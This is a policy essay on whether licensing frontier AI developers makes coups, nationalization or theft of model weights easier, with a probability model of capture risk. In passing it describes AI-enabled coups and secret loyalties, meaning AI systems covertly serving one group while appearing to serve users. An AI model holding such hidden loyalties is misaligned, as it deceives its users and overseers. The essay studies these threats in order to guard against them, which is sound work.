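# Does licensing fewer AI developers make coups and nationalization easier?

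## The claim, the reply and the terms

Licensing of frontier AI is a proposed form of regulation that would require a state permit to train or release the most capable AI systems. The state could refuse the permit, attach conditions to it or withdraw it. Licensing would apply to frontier developers, the organizations that train AI systems at or near the highest capability of their time. Supporters want it mainly as a safety measure. One political objection is that if only a few firms may build the strongest systems, an executive who wants to seize power, or a government that wants to take over the industry, has fewer organizations to bring under control. Supporters answer that a few firms are also easier to inspect, guard and hold to common rules.

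The idea drew wide attention in 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Congress for an agency that would license AI work above some level of capability and could revoke the licence. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* quotes the request. That July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper with 24 listed authors, some employed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, described what such a licence might contain. It distinguishes a licence to deploy a model widely, which resembles the approval a drug needs before sale, from a licence to develop one at all. The reasons it gives for licensing development are that thieves can steal a model before its release and that companies already use models internally by then. A development licence could require protection against theft, a register of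 safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run.

The permit could cover either the activity or the company. This matters for the political objection because a company permit comes closer to a fixed list of who may build AI.

### What there is to take, and who might take it

A trained AI model is, physically, a very large file of numbers, its weights. Whoever copies the weights and has enough hardware can run the system. Capture, as the word is used in this dispute, means that a person, group or government gains control of a developer's most capable systems outside the checks meant to bind it. (Regulatory capture is something else: an industry steering its own regulator. Several critics of licensing complain of that, and readers can easily mistake the complaint for an argument about coups.)

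Executives and staff are the captors closest to control because they already have access. They would still have to get around the board, their colleagues and the firm's security controls. At the extreme, they could attempt an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group illegitimately seizes state power using advanced AI in place of the soldiers and officials whose cooperation earlier plotters needed. They might also plant a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition in the AI system to serve one person or group while appearing to serve its users.

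The home government can use both law and force. Nationalization means that it takes ownership or operating control of a private firm. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer distinguishes "hard" nationalization, which is outright ownership, from a "soft" kind that works through equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships. Soft nationalization can also work through contracts, security rules, permits and pressure, which give officials a say in what a firm builds and who may use it. A licence is therefore one possible instrument. Nationalization can be legitimate, since a legislature can vote for it and courts can supervise it. It becomes capture when officials escape those checks, and a head of government who escaped them could then use the AI systems in a coup.

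Foreign thieves, such as a rival state's intelligence service, want a copy of the model. Theft leaves the original in place, so the thief gains the capability but not exclusive access to it.

A smaller field affects these captors differently. An insider may need to control only one firm, if it is far enough ahead, while a government may need to control all of them. A thief needs only the firm with the weakest security, so having fewer firms to choose from can make theft harder.

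### The claim

Written out as premises, the objection runs like this:

1. A licensing law leaves fewer frontier developers than there would otherwise be.
2. Each remaining developer holds a larger share of the most capable AI.
3. Someone who takes control of one developer therefore gains more, and meets fewer organizations with comparable systems that could resist.
4. A government that wants every frontier system has fewer organizations to take, and the permit already gives it a hold over each.
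5. The remaining developers do not become so much harder to take that the extra difficulty cancels the effect.

The conclusion fails without the last premise, which is easy to leave unstated. A captor's total effort depends on both the number of targets and how well each defends itself, and licence conditions might strengthen those defences.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, makes the capture argument directly in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), a long reply to the white paper. He argues that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, can always be put to harmful use, so a regulator who insists on a guarantee of safety has to keep the public away from the model itself and let people reach it only through a narrow service such as a chatbot. People inside the company keep the full model and can retrain it, study its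 internals and use it to build the next one faster, which widens the gap between them and the public.

Howard then argues that ambitious people with money would respond to that gap by training their own model, for about $100 million on his 2023 figure. Others would use bribery, blackmail or deception to get a model's weights. Those who failed at both would work their way into senior posts at the developers, or at the government departments that decide who gets access. The licensing board would itself be worth capturing, since it would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world". His warning applies only if AI becomes by far the most powerful technology in history. If progress stalls first, he thinks the rules would at worst be unnecessary and give incumbents some advantage.

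Howard also holds, in tension with this argument, that nobody can enforce limits on development, because weights are easy to copy and volunteers could pool their home computers to train a model. If he is right, licensing does not reduce the number of developers much, and anyone who seized the capability would not be the only one to have it. The two positions are consistent if he means more narrowly that companies, governments and criminals willing to pay or steal get the full model, while the law-abiding public does not. That is a serious complaint about unequal access, but it gives weaker support to the claim that reducing the number of *firms* makes a coup easier.

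### The reply

Supporters of licensing can accept that it reduces the number of developers but dispute that this makes coups and nationalization easier. A state has a limited number of people who can audit a frontier developer or defend one against a hostile intelligence service, and it can put more of them at each site if it has three to cover instead of ten. Fewer developers also means fewer stores of model weights for thieves to target, and fewer competitors under pressure to release systems before checking them.

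The research group Forethought notes in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that racing between developers raises the risk of a coup along with other risks, because precautions against all of them take time and investment. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) So having fewer developers could lower the risk of a coup, in addition to any gain in technical safety.

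Common rules are also easier to agree on and enforce among a few firms. A regulator could make a permit conditional on safeguards against insiders, such as requiring two people to approve any change to how a model is trained, or protecting staff who report misconduct. Anderljung and colleagues list whistleblower protection as one way to let regulators see what developers do.

They do not, however, argue that having few developers is good. They warn that regulation can increase the power of incumbents, say that its designers should actively combat this, and suggest subsidies to lower compliance costs for smaller organizations. The licence they describe does not depend on having few holders. A supporter can therefore want the inspections and security rules while regretting any fall in the number of developers. Defending a small number of developers as good in itself is a separate and more contestable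 position.

The reply is weakest when the captor is also the monitor. Inspection and security rules work against a rogue executive or a thief, but they do much less against the home government, which carries out the inspections. An agency that knows where the weights are and who controls access to them has most of what it would need to take them. How convincing the reply is depends a good deal on which captor one fears most, and on whether courts, legislators or outside auditors can watch the agency.

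### One project, a handful, or an open field

"Centralization" can refer to different situations. In a centralized project, a single organization does all the frontier training in a country or bloc. Under licensing, several firms may hold permits and compete. In an open field, anyone with the money and skill may train a frontier system, and some developers publish their models' weights for others to run.

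Forethought compares having one Western AI project with having several. Its best guess is that a single project would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. A lone project could more easily keep its best systems to itself, hide secret loyalties and merge with the state. Forethought is very uncertain about this, but says anyone confident that centralizing would be good should be less confident.

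Forethought's comparison of one AI project with several is often the nearest thing to an analysis of licensing, but it addresses a different question. A field counts as centralized in this comparison only if one project does all the large-scale training, so rules that restrict new training runs do not make a field centralized. In Forethought's example of a well-governed field of several projects, developers seek a central body's approval before they train significantly more capable AI. That is close to a licence, and it falls under the multi-project option, which Forethought tentatively prefers.

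The case against a single project therefore applies only partly to a few licensed developers. Suppose a country has four. Each still has a commercial reason to sell its best systems and keep up with the others, and engineers at three of the companies have the skill and motive to expose malpractice at the fourth. These checks could fail if the firms collude or one pulls far ahead, but a monopoly lacks them from the start. One part of the case does apply, and more strongly as the number of projects falls. There is only one president, with limited attention, so the executive can integrate more closely with each project when there are fewer of them.

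Howard instead compares a few closed companies with open release. Much of his objection would apply to twenty closed companies almost as well as to four, since the public is excluded in both cases. The other analysis is about going from several developers to one. A licensing law might take a country from ten closed developers to four, and neither text estimates how much the risk of capture changes over that range.

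Forethought expects the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement to matter more than the choice between one project and several. Something similar seems likely to be true of licensed firms. If so, the conditions in the permits deserve at least as much attention as the number of permits.

### Who argues what

Few of the reasons critics give for opposing licensing are about coups. In 2023, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that enforcement would fail as training got cheaper and that licences would leave only a handful of companies at the frontier. The harms they listed included security flaws shared by every product built on the same model, identical decisions across employers, control over acceptable speech, influence over opinion,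 and regulatory capture, but not coups or nationalization.

*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, summarises the supporters' case: if only a handful of actors control powerful AI, governments can monitor them. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that this appeals to anyone who expects AI to become a superintelligence, but they do not expect that themselves. They object that restricting who can build AI creates single points of failure, by which they mean a vulnerability that attackers can exploit in every application built on one model, or a defence that collapses once the weights leak. Although the phrase sounds similar, this differs from the capture argument, which is about someone taking over a system and keeping it working.

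They come closer to the government half of the claim in a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. To stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, they write, a state would need a licensing regime with continuing authority over which models companies may release, and its demands would keep growing as capabilities advanced. They cite the US government's designation of Anthropic, a frontier developer, as a supply chain risk as a worrying example of such control. Their argument concerns how much power a permit gives the state over each firm, and it would hold even with fifty licensees. It therefore supports the part of the fourth premise about the permit, but not the part about the number of licensees.

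Thierer opposes both hard and soft nationalization because he thinks political decisions would replace competition and experimentation under government control. That is a reason to oppose a takeover, but it has little bearing on whether licensing makes one more likely.

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent, according to *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, a response by a more pessimistic writer. An estimate that low weakens the case for accepting political risks in exchange for safety, but it isn't evidence that licensing creates those risks.

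A more recent post, Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), shares Howard's worry about the path. It credits checks and balances with the survival of American democracy and argues that the way people develop and deploy AI should itself distribute the technology's power. It doubts that centralized means can lead to a decentralized future. This would count against any licensing scheme that concentrates development now and promises to spread it later.

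On the other side, Anderljung and colleagues want licences only for the highest-risk activities, where the evidence points to large-scale harm and other regulation looks inadequate. In 2023, they thought that licensing the systems of that time could impose excessive burdens. Much of their paper is about a model causing mass harm through misuse or accident, while much of Howard's is about the small group of people left in control of such a model.

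## How licensing would change the number of frontier developers

The objection's first premise is that a licensing law would leave fewer frontier developers than there would otherwise be. Few organizations can afford to train a frontier system even without such a law, so licensing could remove only a few of today's developers. It could reduce the number more by keeping out firms that would have entered later.

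### The field without a licence

By a rough count, at least five American companies were at or near the frontier in 2026. A draft bill from that June would have covered companies that had trained a frontier model and earned at least $500 million a year. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among them. The bill's criteria don't measure how good each company's best model is, so fewer than five may have closely comparable systems at any given time. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also train large models, and a US licence could restrict their American sales but not their training.

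There were few frontier developers even before anyone proposed a licence. Altman testified to the Senate in May 2023 that oversight should focus on the few companies able to train the largest models (GeekWire, 2023). Cost explains much of why there are so few. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016, and that the largest would cost over $1 billion by 2027. At that rate, a company that can just afford a frontier run today would need almost six times as much money for one in two years.

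Although the field is small, the lead has moved between developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each held first place at some point in 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users choose between answers from two unnamed models. Developers that publish their model weights have also stayed fairly close to the leaders. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Its estimate relies on an index of benchmark scores, so the lag could be longer on work that benchmarks measure badly.

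Reaching the frontier gets more expensive each year, so a licence that applies only to the newest and largest systems covers a handful of firms. But matching any fixed level of capability gets cheaper. If the law sets its threshold at one year's frontier and never raises it, the licence will cover many more firms within a few years, including some that are well behind the frontier by then.

### What lawmakers have proposed

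At the 2023 hearing, Altman offered two ways to decide which models would need a licence (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). Congress could set a threshold for the computing used in training, which he thought easiest, or list the capabilities that would require a licence, which he thought more accurate. His examples were the ability to change a person's beliefs or behaviour and the ability to help create new biological agents. Developers whose models did not need a licence would face a lighter framework, because he did not want to slow small companies, open-source projects or individual researchers. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for systems approaching artificial general intelligence but saw no need for it with the models of the day, which means that a licence on those terms would have excluded almost no developers in 2023.

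Fortune (2025) described his May 2025 testimony to senators as "worlds away" from his earlier appearance and quoted him urging them to "keep doing the things that have worked for so long".

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a broader licensing scheme in September 2023. Their outline, reproduced in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), would require licences for companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. An independent body would audit applicants. Licensees would have to test models before deployment, manage risks, govern their data and report incidents. The outline has no exemption for small firms. GPT-4 was the leading model in 2023, but many developers have since matched it for far less money. If Congress had set the threshold at GPT-4's level, the licence requirement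 would now cover developers well behind the frontier.

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, released a much more ambitious framework on October 1, 2026. Her National AI Charter Act would require every AI company doing business in the United States to hold a federal charter, modelled partly on the charters of national banks. The Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026) calls the conditions "a mandatory price of entry into the AI industry". They go far beyond safety testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026):

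- Congress itself would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more. A new National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller ones.
- Every company would need fresh approval every ten years.
- A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. Chartered companies also could not take part in search or social media.
- High-risk systems would have to pass tests in government facilities and receive federal approval before release.
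- Boards would include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate.

The $1 billion figure determines who grants the charter but does not exempt any company. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the framework does not define "AI company", so it is hard to say whether that means a few dozen firms or many thousands.

Jayapal calls her proposal a bill, but as of November 28, 2026, it was a framework that nobody had introduced in Congress. Its next realistic chance is in the Congress that convenes in January 2027. Democrats will control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), while a Republican remains president. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects pressure for frontier safety rules but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government (*Priorities And Prospects For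 AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

### How a licence could thin the field

Some compliance costs are about the same regardless of company size. Suppose complying with a licence costs $20 million a year. That equals 2 percent of the bill for a developer spending $1 billion on a training run, but two-fifths of the budget of a start-up with $50 million. The start-up, however, could not have trained a frontier system for $50 million even without the licence. Fixed costs therefore mostly hurt companies below the frontier, and they reduce the number of frontier developers mainly by preventing small companies from growing into frontier developers.

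Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, made a similar argument about state laws at a panel in December 2026. He argued that inconsistent state requirements could weigh especially heavily on smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He proposed a single national standard, so his argument is a stronger objection to fifty sets of state rules than to one federal licence. Jayapal's conditions, though, might cost far more than the $20 million in the example. Companies would have to get permission for copyrighted training material and pay for it, and an established developer can spread those payments over many more customers.

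Delay may matter more than cost at the frontier. If open-weight developers are about three months behind, a six-month review that applied only to newcomers would triple the gap. A review that applied to everyone would leave the order of the developers unchanged, but incumbents could keep selling their existing models while they waited. A start-up with nothing on the market would have to rely on its investors' money.

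It also matters whether the licence covers deployment or development. A deployment licence could reduce the number of companies selling frontier systems without reducing the number that have them, and how many have them matters more for capture.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from AI risks. Its effect on the number of frontier developers would depend on the level of capability at which the pause began. If developers behind the leaders could keep training up to the existing frontier, they could catch up, and the number of frontier developers would grow. If the pause stopped them too, today's ranking would stay the same. If the new agency then decided who could resume, it would in effect be a licensing body.

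The number of frontier developers probably depends more on how much discretion officials have over entry than on the cost or delay of licensing. An agency that must give a permit to any applicant who passes published tests has little control over how many developers there are. Jayapal's framework gives Congress much more control. Every current frontier developer is worth far more than $1 billion, so each would need Congress's approval, and Congress could turn down an applicant by never voting. If approval took the form of an ordinary act, the president could also veto it, unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to override. Some start-ups would need approval before they had sold a product, since some AI companies reach a $1 billion valuation that early. Losing a charter would be as serious as being denied one, and Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter*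 likens it to a corporate death penalty.

Incumbents may also shape the licensing terms. The usual suspicion is that they will ask for requirements that they already meet and newcomers do not. Altman's 2023 testimony can be read that way, since he asked Congress to license his own industry, though his proposed threshold would have exempted small competitors. Blumenthal and Hawley anticipated the problem and wanted strict conflict-of-interest rules for the licensing body's staff.

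In late 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had proposed a bill limiting when the federal government may halt a model. According to Truthout's summary of that report, *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, the government could act only against an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people, and only with the approval of federal judges in Washington, D.C. Outside evaluators, whose salaries the AI companies might pay, would judge whether the conditions for a halt existed. The proposal is good evidence that frontier developers help write the rules that would govern them, but poor evidence that they use those rules to keep competitors out, because a strict limit on halting models would also protect newcomers.

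The last way licensing could change the number of frontier developers is by restricting open weights. Jayapal's framework would require companies to have an emergency shutdown capability that federal inspectors could trigger. A developer cannot switch off copies of a model that other people have downloaded, so the requirement would seem to rule out publishing the weights of any covered system unless the final text made an exception. The Blumenthal–Hawley outline might have had a similar effect for the most advanced models, since it calls for limits on their transfer to China, Russia and other adversaries, and anyone in those countries can download published weights.

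Frontier developers could stay in business under a ban on open release by keeping their models private and selling access. But the ban would remove the copies that universities, start-ups and foreign firms now run themselves.

### How a licence could leave the field alone, or widen it

Size thresholds are the obvious way to protect small firms, and several recent bills use them, though mostly for duties other than licensing. The June 2026 draft applied its safety-framework requirement to large frontier developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. It licensed only the outside organizations that would verify developers' work. In July, Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It covers only developers that train models using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations,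 according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trahan was reworking the bill in November.

A computing threshold exempts a start-up only until its first frontier training run, so the duties begin just as it is trying to join the leaders. A revenue threshold lets a well-funded newcomer train a frontier system and begin selling it before the duties apply. That allows more developers but is worse for safety, because the newcomer's model may be as dangerous as anyone's. A compromise would be to apply the duties from the first frontier run and help small firms pay for them. The subsidies that Anderljung and colleagues suggested would do roughly that.

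Clear licensing rules can also bring firms in. An investor may hesitate to put $1 billion into a developer without knowing what the law will require next year. A hospital or bank that would otherwise buy only from well-known developers might trust a newcomer that holds a federal licence. I can only guess how many frontier developers this would add, but I expect few because entry is so expensive.

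Jayapal makes the stronger claim that her charter would open up the market. In The Capitol Forum's op-ed *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), she argues that admitting only compliant companies would break the large technology firms' hold on AI and "allow alternative responsible AI models to emerge". Separating infrastructure from models is the part of her framework most likely to do this. If a company that owns data centres could not also build models, it would have no model of its own to favour, and independent developers might get computing on better terms. The framework also bans exclusive bundling deals.

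But separation could shrink the field too. Google builds frontier models, designs chips, runs data centres and owns the largest search engine. It could spin off its AI laboratory as an independent company, which would leave the number of developers unchanged, or give up the laboratory, which would reduce the number by one. Meta would face a similar choice because of its social networks. Independent developers would find it harder to raise money, because cloud companies have been among their biggest investors and the framework prohibits cross-equity stakes. I don't think anyone can say yet whether the total would rise or fall. Congress could also separate infrastructure from models through competition law without requiring a charter, so any new developers that entered because of separation would not be a benefit of licensing itself.

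### Evidence from privacy law and banking

Nobody has tried frontier licensing for long enough to measure its effect, so the evidence has to come from other industries. One well-studied case is the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, that more than 27,000 popular websites used. In the week after enforcement began, the websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15 percent. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17 percent, with suppliers owned by Google and Facebook gaining share.

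The overall 17 percent effect faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. That exception seems relevant to frontier AI, which a licensing agency would also watch closely. However, the study measures market share, and a small supplier that loses customers still exists. The study therefore bears more directly on the objection's second premise, that each remaining developer holds a larger share, than on the first.

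Jayapal uses banking as her model, and it is closer to licensing than the privacy law, which let suppliers operate without permission. The number of new US banks fell from more than 100 a year before the 2008 financial crisis to almost none after it. In *Where Are All the New Banks?* (2016), Adams and Gramlich built a statistical model of decisions to open a bank, using data from 1976 to 2013. They estimated that at least 75 percent of the decline would have happened without the stricter post-crisis regulation that many people blamed, because a weak economy and low interest rates had made banking less profitable.

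Regulation could still account for up to a quarter of a very large fall, and they found that effect hard to isolate. Their result also concerns a tightening of existing rules. American banks already needed charters before the crisis, when more than 100 new ones opened in a normal year. So many firms can enter a licensed industry, at least where a founder can start small. A local bank can open with tens of millions of dollars and serve one town, but nobody can enter frontier AI on that scale.

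I take from Adams and Gramlich a caution about attributing changes in the number of developers to licensing. If the United States adopted a licence in 2027 and had three frontier developers in 2030, critics would blame the licence, but rising training costs might have produced the same number. Observers could also overlook a licence's effect. If training became much cheaper, many new firms might be able to reach the frontier, and a licence that held the number at five would be keeping them out even if no existing company closed. The strength of the first premise therefore depends largely on future training costs.

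In the early nineteenth century, founders of an American bank generally needed a special act of their state legislature, so politicians decided case by case who could compete. New York changed this in 1838 with a law that let anyone who met set conditions open a bank, and dozens opened within a few years. Jayapal's framework would have an agency approve companies worth less than $1 billion. For companies above that threshold, which include all the current frontier developers, it is closer to New York's system before 1838.

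## How the number of developers enters the risk of capture

Suppose the objection's first premise is right, and a licensing law leaves a country with three frontier developers instead of ten. Whether that makes capture more or less likely depends largely on how many developers the captor needs. The calculation below shows how much this matters, using illustrative probabilities because nobody knows the real ones.

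### The formula and an example

Take n developers of equal size. Over some fixed period, say ten years, each has the same probability p of falling to a captor, and what happens at one has no effect on the others. Let k be the capture threshold, the number of developers a captor must control to hold decisive power. The probability that at least k of the n fall is

$$P = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, p^{j} (1-p)^{n-j}$$

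In the formula, p^j is the probability that a particular set of j developers is captured, and (1−p)^(n−j) is the probability that none of the others is. The bracketed term is the number of possible sets of j developers. Multiplying the three terms gives the probability that exactly j developers are captured, and the formula adds these probabilities for every j from k to n.

The formula assumes that a single captor controls every captured developer. If three rival plotters each took one developer, none would control three, so the formula somewhat overstates the risk when k is above one.

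If each developer has a 5 percent chance of being captured (p) and one captured developer is enough (k = 1), then ten developers all avoid capture with probability 0.95^10, or 59.9 percent, which leaves a 40.1 percent chance of capture. With three developers, the chance is 14.3 percent. Three developers are therefore safer than ten unless each of the three has more than about a 15.7 percent chance of being captured.

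Now suppose the captor needs 30 percent of the country's total frontier capability. Ten equal developers have 10 percent each, so the captor must take three of them, which has a probability of 1.15 percent. Three equal developers have a third each, so taking one is enough, and the probability is again 14.3 percent. The smaller field is now about twelve times as risky. To make it no riskier than the larger one, licensing would have to cut each developer's risk from 5 percent to about 0.4 percent.

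Supporters of licensing expect closer inspection and better security to lower p. If p fell in proportion to the staff at each site, going from ten developers to three would cut it from 5 percent to 1.5 percent. The risk with three developers would then be 4.4 percent. This is far below the 40.1 percent risk with ten developers if one capture suffices, but almost four times the 1.15 percent risk with ten if the captor needs 30 percent of capability.

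Some of the improvement might come from common rules that would work just as well with ten developers. If such rules halved p for all ten, the chance of three or more captures would fall from 1.15 percent to 0.16 percent. Better security at each developer reduces the risk by a larger proportion when a captor has to capture several of them.

### The steps between ten and three

The table keeps p at 5 percent and varies the number of developers. The figure in brackets is the number that the captor needs.

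| Developers | One is enough | 30% of capability | More than half of capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40.1% (1) | 1.15% (3) | 0.0003% (6) |
| 7 | 30.2% (1) | 0.38% (3) | 0.02% (4) |
| 6 | 26.5% (1) | 3.3% (2) | 0.009% (4) |
| 4 | 18.5% (1) | 1.4% (2) | 0.05% (3) |
| 3 | 14.3% (1) | 14.3% (1) | 0.7% (2) |

When the captor needs 30 percent of capability, the risk can rise or fall as the number of developers shrinks. Going from ten developers to seven cuts the risk by two-thirds, because the captor still needs three and has fewer to choose from. Going from seven to six raises it almost ninefold, because two developers with a sixth of capability each are now enough. A law that cut the number from ten to four would barely change the risk, but losing one more developer would multiply it by ten.

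In practice, thresholds are blurry and developers differ in size, so the jumps are unlikely to be this sharp. Still, removing a developer matters most when it lets the captor succeed by capturing one fewer developer. Knowing that a particular law reduces the number of developers is therefore not enough to determine whether it makes capture easier.

The objection looks strongest if the captor needs more than half of all capability, because the risk then rises from about 1 in 360,000 with ten developers to about 1 in 140 with three. But figures as small as 1 in 360,000 depend heavily on the assumption that captures are independent, which is probably false.

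### Acts that take every developer at once

A government need not take developers one at a time. In common-cause capture, a single act, such as an emergency order, takes control of all of them. If q is the probability of such an act, the total risk becomes

$$P_{\text{total}} = q + (1-q)\,P$$

With q at 2 percent, if the captor needs 30 percent of capability, the risk is 3.1 percent with ten developers and 16.0 percent with three. If the captor needs more than half, the risk is 2.0 percent with ten developers and 2.7 percent with three. Without q, having three developers in that second case was about 2,600 times as risky as having ten, but with q included it is only about a third riskier. Even with a hundred developers, the total risk would not fall below 2 percent.

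The number of developers therefore protects against the common act only if q depends on n. It might, since ten companies are more likely than three to include one that refuses an order and fights it in court. If q were 2 percent for ten developers and 3 percent for three, the risk for three in the more-than-half case would be 3.7 percent. For three developers to be as safe as ten in that case, their q would have to be about 1.3 percent.

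Permits give officials power over developers, which could also raise q even if the number of developers stays the same. With ten developers and a threshold of three, doubling q from 2 to 4 percent raises the total risk from 3.1 to 5.1 percent.

### Unequal developers, linked failures and a larger prize

The least realistic assumption is that developers are equal in size. Suppose that one of ten developers has 40 percent of all capability and the other nine share the rest equally. A captor who needs 30 percent can take either the leader alone or five of the others. Taking five is so unlikely that the total risk is almost exactly the leader's 5 percent risk of capture. If there are instead three developers, with 80, 10 and 10 percent, the captor has to take the leader, so the risk is again 5 percent. When one developer is this far ahead, a licence that removed only small developers would hardly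 affect the risk, unless their absence became the reason the leader stayed ahead.

Captures may also be linked, because developers might use the same cloud provider or security contractor, or because a captor might use the first developer's AI systems to break into the next. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of bad conditions in which p is 32 percent for every developer, and that p is otherwise 2 percent. The average is still 5 percent, but the chance of three or more captures among ten developers rises from 1.15 to 6.8 percent because captures now tend to happen together. The chance of at least one among three falls slightly, from 14.3 to 12.1 percent. Captures are still more likely to reach the 30 percent threshold with three developers than with ten, but less than twice as likely instead of twelve times.

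Developers might also collude. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, an essay on whether a single AI project would hold too much power, raises this worry about a small number of projects. In the formula, several colluding developers would count as one. Collusion is presumably easier among three developers than among ten, which is an argument against having only a few.

Licensing fewer developers can also increase the number of capture attempts each one faces. Suppose there are ten would-be captors, each of whom makes one attempt with a 5 percent chance of success. With ten developers, each faces one attempt. If licensing leaves three, and no captor gives up, each developer faces about three attempts and its p rises to about 15.7 percent. This is the break-even figure from the first example because, when one success is enough, ten attempts have a 40.1 percent chance of producing one, however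 many developers they are spread across. In this case, a small field has no safety advantage unless some captors give up or defences improve. If the captor needs 30 percent of capability, the chance of capturing that much is 1.15 percent with ten developers and 40.1 percent with three.

A more valuable project could also attract new groups seeking to capture it. Forethought expects that a single project might provoke earlier and more serious attacks on its model weights, leaving less time to build defences. Merging developers leaves fewer security systems to break, but the number of people and buildings to protect still grows with the project's total size. Forethought thinks that a single project's weights would be harder to steal, but can't tell whether the stronger motive to steal them would outweigh the added difficulty.

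Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* gives a simple model of such a contest. An attacker and a defender each compare the cost of effort with the value of winning. If the defender has the lower ratio of cost to value, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to keep him away. If the attacker has the lower ratio, the defender has to make the maximum effort and the attacker keeps trying. Licensing fewer developers raises the stakes for both sides, so p could either drop sharply or jump. A company counts its own losses from capture and not the country's, so the captor's stakes could easily grow faster than the company's. That would be a reason for the state to pay for some of the security.

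### Weakest links and best shots

Economists have studied a similar problem in the supply of public goods. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the amount a community gets need not be the sum of what its members contribute. It equals the smallest contribution under a weakest-link rule and the largest under a best-shot rule.

If the public good is a country's resistance to capture, then k = 1, where the captor needs only one developer, is the weakest-link case, because the country is only as safe as its most vulnerable developer. If he needs every developer (k = n), one holdout is enough to stop him, which is the best-shot case. Most thresholds lie between the two. A captor who can pick his targets will go for the k easiest, so the country's safety depends on the kth weakest developer. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) studies a range of such intermediate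 cases, in which weak or strong contributions count for more but don't determine the outcome alone.

Varian finds that adding people makes a weakest-link system less reliable if effort is harder for some than for others, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds it especially hard. Adding people makes a system more reliable when total effort counts, and he treats the best-shot case the same way. So supporters and opponents of licensing can both find their conclusion in this literature, depending on the threshold they assume.

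Adding identical people to a weakest-link system in Varian's model leaves its reliability unchanged, because each matches the others' effort. The binomial capture formula differs when k = 1, since each added developer might fall by chance and so raises the risk, even if all the developers are identical.

Hirshleifer's main finding was that people underprovide a public good less severely under the weakest-link rule than under the best-shot rule. A developer that expects others to hold out has less reason to spend money on protecting the country from capture. That could make p higher in a field of ten, in the cases where ten developers seem safest. But at the 30 percent threshold, p would have to nearly triple, from 5 to about 13.5 percent at each of the ten, before they were as risky as three developers at 5 percent. Every developer also has its own secrets and customers to protect, which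 should limit how far it relies on the others.

### What nobody has measured

Nobody has measured k, q or how p changes with n for frontier developers, and whether licensing raises or lowers the risk of capture depends on all three. Expert surveys do not supply these estimates. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated the severity of "power centralization". That category also covers the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so even a precise rating would not show how likely a captor is to take one company or how many he would need.

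An older dispute about nuclear security also depended on an unmeasured relationship, between the number of guards at a site and how secure it is. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards might produce less security, partly because each new guard could be working for the attackers and partly because guards may slack off when they can rely on colleagues. A simulation in Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses about how extra guards can backfire, but it can't establish how strong those effects are at real sites.

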